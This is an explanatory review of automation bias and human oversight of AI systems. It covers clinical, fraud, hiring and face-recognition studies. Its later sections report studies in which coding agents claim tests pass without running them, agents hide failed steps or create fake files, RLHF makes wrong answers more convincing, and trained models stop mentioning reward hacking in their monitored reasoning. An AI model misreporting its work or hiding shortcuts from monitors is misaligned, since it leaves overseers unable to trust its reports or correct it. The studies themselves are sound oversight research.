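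In the randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

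Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the faulty set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the rest, scores on the faulty cases were about 28 points lower.

The trial shows that physicians reasoned worse when the model's advice was wrong, even though they had recently studied the weaknesses of such models and were free to ignore this one. As Sánchez notes, this does not show that the course was useless, because the trial had no group of untrained physicians. It also had no group without the model, so it can't show whether partly faulty advice is worse than none.

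People may treat a machine's advice much as they treat a person's. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. A clerk might also have accepted "bank details verified" from a colleague. But an agent may summarize every case, whereas a colleague usually summarizes only a few a day.

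### When following the aid is reasonable

In other settings, people trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 after finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it, even when it had outperformed human forecasters. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the topic find some aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The same article reports that when AI alone did better than people, having a person double-check its work made the results significantly worse.

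Sánchez reviews a trial in which fifty physicians worked on difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The researchers did not test which explanation was correct.

Doctors in working clinics also seem less easily swayed than the laboratory results suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments by comparing clinical notes from consultations with and without its help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against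 wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about automation bias, because the researchers did not plant errors to see whether physicians would catch them.

Even the students in the flight simulator did better overall with their unreliable aid than students without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they gave 83.0 correct responses on average, compared with 71.9 for students without it. On the 12 events that it got wrong, they gave about 5.6, compared with 11.8. The aid therefore added about 11 correct responses and lost about six. If all events mattered equally and these rates held, the aid would have helped overall as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five.

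It can therefore be sensible to follow an aid without checking it, and to accept some errors as the price. Checking is worthwhile when

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance that the aid is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss that catching it would avoid and c the cost of the check. Suppose that checking an invoice takes $8 of the clerk's time and catches 80% of wrong payments, and that a wrong payment loses $5,000 on average. The check pays for itself if the agent is wrong more than once in 500 payments. If it is wrong once in 1,000, each check saves $4 on average and costs $8, and a clerk who skips it is saving the company money.

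The calculation fails against an attacker, who can choose the case. The clerk learns e from honest invoices, but a fraudster who knows that clerks skip the check on familiar suppliers will imitate one and bill for well above the average loss. So skipping checks may be a reasonable way to handle honest mistakes and still be useless as a security control.

An accepted error alone does not prove bias. Proving it requires knowing whether better evidence was available, whether the person knew it was better, and how much time or effort it would have taken to look at it. It also requires comparing the result with those of people working unaided, because an error in a case that nobody could have got right is not evidence of the aid's influence.

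The flight-simulator experiment meets these conditions better than most. The gauges were on the same screen as the aid, the students knew that the gauges were always right, and students without the aid missed almost nothing. The students with the aid tracked the target with the joystick no better than the others, and they found the work just as hard. If they were shifting attention from the gauges to the joystick, doing so had no measurable benefit.

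The case for bias is weaker for the pathologists. Researchers often measure reliance by the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. An expert who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That weight is about right if the advice is independent of the expert's own estimate and equally accurate. Rosbach and colleagues note that people average only about 0.3 in studies of advice in general.

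The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen, but it is also roughly what a sensible person would do with a second opinion of similar quality. Averaging two estimates sometimes makes a good one worse, so some of the 7% may result from an approach that made the experts more accurate overall. The pathologists relied on the AI more when they were short of time, which could also be reasonable, since their own rushed estimates deserved less weight.

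Qazi and colleagues' follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), raises a similar difficulty. Seventy-two trained physicians reviewed ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. They may have thought harder because of the rating, or they may have learned from it which recommendations were wrong. If they learned which were wrong, some of the errors in the group without ratings came from a lack of information.

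### Does using the aid wear down the reviewer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a point similar to Bainbridge's about fading skills, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let a system do the work get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing problems, skills they need to judge the system's work. They also lose track of what is going on, since approving a plan step by step gives a much poorer grasp of it than carrying it out. Repeated approval prompts tire them as well. As a result, reviewers know least about rare, unfamiliar cases, where their judgement matters most.

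The most direct evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But when doctors worked without AI, Budzyń and colleagues found that their detection rate was lower after AI had been introduced. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

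The 95% confidence interval for that fall of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The researchers also compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal change could account for some of the drop. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss among physicians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a panel of experts, likewise treats as early the evidence that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias.

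Even if the Polish result holds up, it concerns only how well doctors find growths without AI. The study did not measure whether they had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the skill that review depends on. The two skills are probably related, because a doctor who no longer spots an adenoma unaided is unlikely to notice when the AI misses one. But a doctor who uses the system every day might also learn where it tends to fail.

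Mitchell and colleagues offer more indirect evidence for AI agents: developers' reports that they struggle to stay attentive, observations of experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. These findings fit the argument, but none comes from a study that followed reviewers of agents over months to see whether they approve more harmful actions. Liu and colleagues add a concern that people who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skills. That would be a worse problem for review, because retraining can restore only skills that a person once had.

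Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to keep up. The difference does make adaptation harder, but only long-term studies can show how much people will adapt.

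The most serious part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is also the least tested. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of human approval. If tired reviewers approve fluent, confident summaries without reading them closely, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour summaries that are easy to approve. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely, and the next round of training starts from even poorer judgements. Some evidence supports individual steps, such as users' preference for agreeable models over more critical ones. Mitchell and colleagues call the full loop "potential", and they cite no case in which anyone has observed it.

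## What do AI-written summaries and reports leave out?

A summary can mislead a reviewer even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an engineer tests a new version of a company's payment software and writes this note:

> I ran the new version on a copy of last month's 4,000 invoices. It was 40% faster than the old one and got 3,988 right. It would have sent the other 12 payments to closed accounts. Those were the only invoices from suppliers that changed banks last month. Old data in the cache may be the cause. I cleared the cache on Friday and have seen no errors since, but I have not rerun the 12, and no other supplier has changed banks.

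The manager who decides whether to install the new version might receive either of two summaries. One is favourable:

> The new version is 40% faster and got 3,988 of 4,000 invoices right. The engineer cleared the cache on Friday and has seen no errors since.

The other is unfavourable:

> The new version got every invoice wrong for suppliers that had recently changed banks. The engineer has a possible explanation but has not rerun those invoices.

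Both summaries are accurate, but a manager would probably install the software after reading the favourable one and wait after reading the unfavourable one. The favourable summary omits what the 12 errors had in common, and the unfavourable one omits the 3,988 successes. They also emphasise different results from the same test, either the 99.7% success rate overall or the 100% failure rate for suppliers with new accounts. Order matters because a manager in a hurry may read only the first sentence, which in the favourable summary contains only good news.

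The favourable summary also omits the engineer's admission that nobody has rerun the 12 invoices. The software has not since handled any cases like the ones that went wrong, so "no errors since" is not evidence that it would now handle them correctly. A reviewer could not learn this by reading the summary more carefully.

### Changes of tone and lost qualifications

Language models often change the tone of what they summarise. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older models on summarising 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases on average. Most changes were to or from neutral, and no model turned positive into negative or the reverse in more than about 4%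 of summaries. About 6% of summaries leaned clearly towards the beginning of the source, which is a problem if the source has a warning at the end.

A changed label doesn't always mean the summary is bad. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and light weight, complains about its storage and returns it. The labelling model classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative. But the summary included the return, which is arguably what a shopper most needs to know.

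Instructions did little to prevent these changes. When Alessa and colleagues told one of the models not to omit anything or change the sentiment, the tone changed in 15.2% of its review summaries, compared with 14.5% without the instruction. Summarising the beginning, middle and end separately improved coverage of the whole text, but the share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%.

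Summaries of research often lose qualifications. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts and looked for claims that had become broader. For example, a summary might turn a finding that a drug "was effective" in the patients studied into a statement that it "is effective". Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three did so in 26–73% of cases.

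In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, about 55% of the models' summaries would have. An agent that generalised the engineer's note in the same way would turn "got 3,988 right on last month's invoices" into "processes invoices correctly", and the manager would not know that anything was missing.

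### Do readers change their minds?

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate, on a five-point scale, four products that a friend supposedly wanted them to buy, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants saw each product's Amazon description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. They rated the product after each step. The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each of Amazon's own summaries by reversing its judgements, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up".

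On average, the AI summary moved people's attitude to the product 0.64 points toward the summary's view. The effect was about 0.89 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.39 when it came after them, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. A negative summary shown first had by far the largest effect, about 1.5 points. A positive one shown first had an effect of only 0.3, perhaps because the product description had already made a good impression. About half the time, people did not change their rating after reading the AI summary, so the shifts among the rest were larger than the average. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

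An approval prompt shows the clerk the agent's text first and the source documents later, if at all, which is the order that gave the summary most influence in the experiment. It is some reassurance that reading the reviews could still correct a first impression. But participants spent no money, and the researchers reversed the summaries' judgements instead of leaving facts out, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of omission. A study by Govers and colleagues, described by Wang and colleagues, is closer to that question. It found that AI summaries of polarised social media discussions led readers to think the discussions were balanced.

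Wording can also affect a decision when the facts stay the same, which psychologists call a framing effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as either gains or losses. Before choosing, they could open cards with more information. When they opened at most one card, the share of decisions favoring the safe option differed by 19 percentage points between the two wordings. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. Extra information may protect people from framing, but the students decided how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been less susceptible anyway.

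Someone can also arrange true statements so that they suggest a conclusion none of them supports. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system built to do this with posts about news events. The system tried to promote 1,090 rumours to 14 other AI models without stating any of the rumours as fact. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later mentioned the officer's death. One model concluded that the officer was the first victim, although the posts didn't establish the order of deaths.

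Some of the accepted conclusions were more reasonable than this one. For example, a model read posts that mentioned a lost radar signal and a timestamp of 9:39, and inferred that an aircraft had disappeared from radar then. The experiment also had no human readers. But an agent can make such a mistake before a reviewer sees anything, and then state its inference as fact in the summary. A clerk who checked each underlying email would find nothing false in it.

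Software can help reviewers find omissions by comparing a summary with its source. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers, who often work from summaries of testimony that runs to hundreds of pages. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. Farzi and colleagues did not test whether lawyers catch more omissions with it. If the model fails to extract a fact, the tool cannot flag that fact as missing from the summary.

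### What coding agents report about their own work

Agents also write reports on their own work. A developer who gives a coding agent a task often comes back to a short final message about changed files, passing tests and a fixed bug. Researchers can compare that message with the agent's action log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, did this for 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. The logs contained 355,942 actions, such as opening a file or running a command. A language model split each report into separate claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one action, using file names and commands where possible and the language model's judgement otherwise. They defined omission as the share of actions that no claim matched:

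omission = 1 − (logged actions that match a claim) / (all logged actions)

Reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions and left out the other 90.6%, across the 5,115 sessions where this could be calculated.

Much of this omission is unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Four claims can match at most four actions, so a report of that length on such a session omits at least 93% of the actions. A claim such as "updated all the tests" counts as one action even if it truthfully covers twenty. Reviewers also don't need to know about every file the agent opened. The 9.4% therefore measures how compressed the reports are, not how much important information they leave out. Omission is also a poor warning sign, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's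 code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. They gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the actions that the report implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each list by its F1, which combines precision (the share of listed actions that match the log) and recall (the share of logged actions that the list includes):

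F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. The average here was 0.202. F1 also depends heavily on the list's length, so an accurate but very short list can score near 0.2. If the log has 59 actions and the model lists only seven, all of them correct, precision is 1, recall is 0.12 and F1 is 0.21. The instructions barred the model from adding steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, but an experienced developer might fill in many of them correctly.

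### "All tests pass"

A missing check matters more than a missing file name. About a third of the claims in the reports described outcomes instead of actions. One report included the sentence "All tests pass," but the agent had not run the tests. The session log contained twelve actions, and every command was a text search through the test files. Another report described changes as pushed to the shared repository, but the log contained no such step.

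The tests might well have passed if the agent had run them, but the developer would read the same sentence either way.

Nobody knows how common such claims are, because the measure that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich designed to count them failed its validation. They used a language model to classify whether the log supported each claim that simple matching could not settle, then checked 99 of these verdicts by hand. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, while a person reading the same logs marked 36%. They agreed on 56% of the claims, only a little better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model marked the claim as supported and the person did not.

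Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. The hand-checked sample doesn't provide a reliable rate either, because it left out the claims that were easiest to match. But the failed validation is useful to anyone who plans to have one language model check another's reports, because it showed that the checking model was much too lenient even with the log available. The omission figures partly depend on the same model, but its leniency would make omission look smaller than it is.

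### Reports that drift back to the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start and then depart from it. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, they abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. This isn't necessarily a fault. An agent may find a better approach once it has read the code, and developers were no more likely to correct the work when the agent had abandoned steps. But a report based on the plan instead of the actual work could list a skipped test as done.

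To look for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted each plan, log and report into a sequence of the six action types. They calculated how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan, then subtracted how much appeared in the same order in the log. A positive result means the report resembles the plan more than the work. The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive result. However, the result tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). After the largest departures, reports typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

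The measure itself produces part of this trend. When the log contains the whole plan in order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the result cannot be positive. It can become positive only once the agent departs from the plan. This does not explain why the typical result became positive after the largest departures, so the drift is probably real, but the correlation overstates it. The measure also compares only types of action, so it cannot show whether a report mentions a particular step that the agent skipped. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only coding agents and make no claim about why the drift occurs.

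### Agents that conceal failed steps

In ordinary sessions, it is hard to know which steps failed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) made steps fail on purpose by giving 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, for example because a tool was broken. They call it "upward deception" when the final report makes a task look more successful than it was, whether or not the model had anything like an intention to deceive.

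| Problem | What the agent did | Average across models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file-reading tool | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File without the necessary information | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| Unreadable file beside one with a similar name | Answered from the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| File to download does not exist | Did not report the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
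| File to download does not exist | Created a fake file in its place | 45.0% | 0–70% |

In one medical task, an agent logged that it had found no dose for the blood thinner Xarelto, but still gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. A fake file is worse for a reviewer than an unsupported answer, because a reviewer who opens the file to check the answer will find that the two agree.

Requiring an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, could make concealment more likely. Many of the tasks had this requirement, and when Guo and colleagues removed it for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Companies often require fixed formats so that other software can read the output. This is another reason for an approval form to accept "not checked" as an entry.

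Telling the same three models not to guess and to report any problems reduced concealment from 64–83% to 25–50%. These rates come from models released by 2025 and from tasks that Guo and colleagues designed to fail, so they do not measure how often current agents conceal failures in everyday work.

### How training can make reports more misleading

Guo and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because developers reward answers that look helpful and complete more than admissions of failure. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had already found evidence of a similar problem. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. Wen and colleagues trained models this way on reading-comprehension and programming tasks, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers.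 The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers. Correctness improved, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. In reading comprehension, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators more often said they were unsure. The harm therefore came mainly from what the training rewarded. But developers can use a perfect reward only when they know the right answer, and they don't know it for much of the work people give to agents.

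Developers have since tried to train deception out of their models, with uneven results. According to Guo and colleagues, OpenAI took specific measures against deception in GPT-5. The model always reported the failure when the file to download did not exist, but when the file existed and the download tool was missing, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of tasks.

Another approach is to monitor a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that this could reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, and that it could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training improved behaviour, but with too much of it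 the models kept taking shortcuts and stopped revealing them in their reasoning.

Google later found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

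If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone judging the model by how often it discussed shortcuts would have thought it had improved a lot. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

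Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers would find it harder to avoid penalising what it writes in the final report. When they train a model on human approval, the report is often all the evaluator sees, so a report that conceals a failed step can earn a higher reward than one that discloses it.

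## How does a ranked list decide what reviewers examine?

Software often determines which cases a reviewer opens, before an agent's report affects what the reviewer learns about them. Fraud detectors, recruitment tools and face-recognition systems score each item and list the highest scores first. Reviewers never see the items below the point where they stop reading. Among the items they read, they may give more attention to those near the top. They may also treat a high position as evidence, so that a face looks more like the suspect's because it came first.

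### Below the cut-off

Suppose a bank's software raises 10,000 fraud alerts in a day, of which 20 are real, and an analyst has time to read only the top 200. The ranking puts 15 of the real alerts in that 200. This is a good ranking, because 7.5% of the alerts the analyst reads are real, compared with about 0.05% of the rest. But even an analyst who recognises every fraud they read will find only 15 of the 20, or 75%. One who recognises 80% of the frauds they read will find 12, or 60%.

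A manager who rechecks all 200 of the analyst's decisions will learn nothing about the other five frauds. Someone has to read alerts from below the cut-off. If the analyst reads a random 100 of the remaining 9,800, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the five is

1 − (1 − 100/9,800)⁵ ≈ 5%

To have a 50% chance of finding one, the analyst would need to read about 1,270 more alerts, over six times the normal day's work.

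A fraudster who can push an alert down to 201st place doesn't need to deceive the analyst. The fraudster could make the fraud look more ordinary, or set off a few hundred harmless alerts that score higher. If these tactics left only five of the 20 real alerts in the top 200, the maximum share that review could catch would fall to 25%. The analyst might notice only an apparent drop in fraud.

### Fingerprint lists

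When police search a fingerprint database, software returns a list of similar prints, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches the mark from the crime scene. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the list affects that decision. They sent lists for 160 marks to 23 experienced examiners as part of their normal casework, without telling them about the study. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and the examiners had to reach a conclusion on every one. For any given mark, the matching print was first on some examiners' lists and near the top, near the bottom or last on others. Most examiners received a list without it.

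Examiners failed to identify the matching print in 26% of cases when it came first, 28% when it was near the top, 31% when it was near the bottom and 26% when it came last. These differences were not statistically significant. But examiners spent longer on a matching print when it came first, and in quick comparisons they were more likely to miss a match lower down the list than one at the top. The examiners chose how long to spend on each print, so this doesn't prove that haste caused the errors.

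Examiners wrongly declared a match only 49 times in 55,200 comparisons, mostly with prints in the first two positions on the list. Dror and Wertheim set aside 37 of these errors as possible slips, such as a double click, and the other 12 were also concentrated near the top. They attribute the errors to position rather than similarity because some examiners chose a wrong print when the right one was lower on the same list. This argument is not conclusive, because the software had probably put the most similar wrong prints near the top, and a convincing wrong print can fool an examiner whether or not the right one comes later. In a second experiment, they shuffled some lists and again found false matches concentrated near the top, but they analyzed the shuffled and unshuffled lists together.

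The examiners in this study had to check every candidate. Some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they find a match, so an examiner who accepted a false match at the top of the list would also not see the true one further down.

### Choosing between look-alikes

A list can cause errors even when its order carries no information. The Australian Passport Office uses face-recognition software to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares each applicant's photo with those of existing passport holders and returns the closest matches for an officer to check. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested officers on lists of eight faces from this system. Half of the lists included an earlier photo of the applicant. The researchers put the faces in random positions, so the results reflect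 the difficulty of the choice rather than the effect of rank.

Passport officers who checked lists of possible face matches as part of their daily work gave the right answer for 48.1% of the lists, with 18 seconds for each. Untrained people scored 47.6%. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no frauds. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1%. They picked the wrong face less often than the others, but when the applicant was on the list, they were just as likely to say that nobody matched. Years of service made no measurable difference for either the officers or the examiners.

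The task was hard partly because the software had searched more than a million photos for strangers who resembled the applicant. As a database grows, the closest stranger in it looks more like the person in the photo, so searching a larger database can make the reviewer's decision harder. Real lists also contain a match far less than half the time. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and they suspect that officers would miss more matches at such low rates.

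### Search results and votes

Rank can also influence opinions. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported five experiments in two countries and found that biased search rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

In a follow-up study, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) built a mock search engine with 30 real web pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Half of the pages favoured Cameron and half favoured Miliband. All participants could open all 30 pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the most pro-Cameron pages first and the most pro-Miliband pages last, another saw the reverse, and a third saw them alternate. Participants read short, neutral biographies and stated a preference,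 then searched for up to 15 minutes and stated their preference again.

Votes for the candidate whom the ranking favoured rose by 39.0%, so for every 100 people who preferred that candidate before searching, 139 did afterwards. A banner warning that the ranking was biased reduced the increase to 22.1%, labelling each result with the candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8%, and only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated it.

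The experiment doesn't show that people treated rank itself as evidence. The pages at the top all favoured one candidate, so their content alone could have persuaded someone who read only those pages. The warnings led people to spend more time on lower results, which suggests that attention explains at least part of the effect. The participants came from 39 countries, and many probably had no firm opinion of either candidate, so an expert reviewer might be harder to sway.

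Noticing the bias was not enough to protect people. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, reports that the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias in one of the 2015 experiments shifted further than the rest, and suggests that they trusted computers too much. But the people who read the most one-sided pages may also have been the most likely to notice the bias, in which case noticing it did not cause the larger shift.

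### Recommendations in hiring

In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such review corrects a biased tool. The study analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online, who were not professional recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, two were men of another race with similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people of one race and one of the other.

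Participants could see every résumé, so the experiment measured the influence of the tool's advice without the effect of a cut-off. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

| The tool's advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Share of decisions favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% |
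| Recommends only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favours other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices followed the moderate bias almost exactly. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the tool recommended only non-white candidates than when it gave no advice.

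This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and using the tool to break the tie did not lower the quality of the interview list. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether people would follow the tool in rejecting a clearly better candidate. But when a tool breaks hundreds of ties in favour of the same group, that is discrimination. An auditor might find nothing wrong with any single choice, so the employer would have to compare selection rates across many decisions to detect it.

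### Arrests after face-recognition searches

Police who use face recognition to identify suspects have the same problem as the passport officers, but their mistakes can put innocent people in jail. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio is suing the detective, whom he accuses of failing to verify his identity.

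In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). She spent six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota that she had not committed. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

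If the complaints are accurate, the software proposed a face in each case and the police accepted it without checking whether the person could have committed the crime. Phone records, card payments or a work rota might have shown where Osorio and Lipps were at the time. Asking a colleague or witness to compare the photos would have been a much weaker check, because the software had picked these faces for their resemblance to the suspect, and a colleague or witness would have seen the same resemblance.

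According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy that a match was only a lead and could not establish identity on its own. The policy was sound, but it evidently didn't prevent the arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined to grant the detective immunity at this stage. The ruling gives detectives a personal reason to look for corroboration, which may change their behaviour more than the policy did.

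More than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years are linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many mistaken arrests never became public.

### Where ranking worked: breast screening

Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, is a much more favourable example. In the MASAI trial, software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.

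Among the first 80,033 women in the trial, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, Sánchez reports. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports a later analysis that found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. It also reports that interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed only to show that the AI group did no worse.

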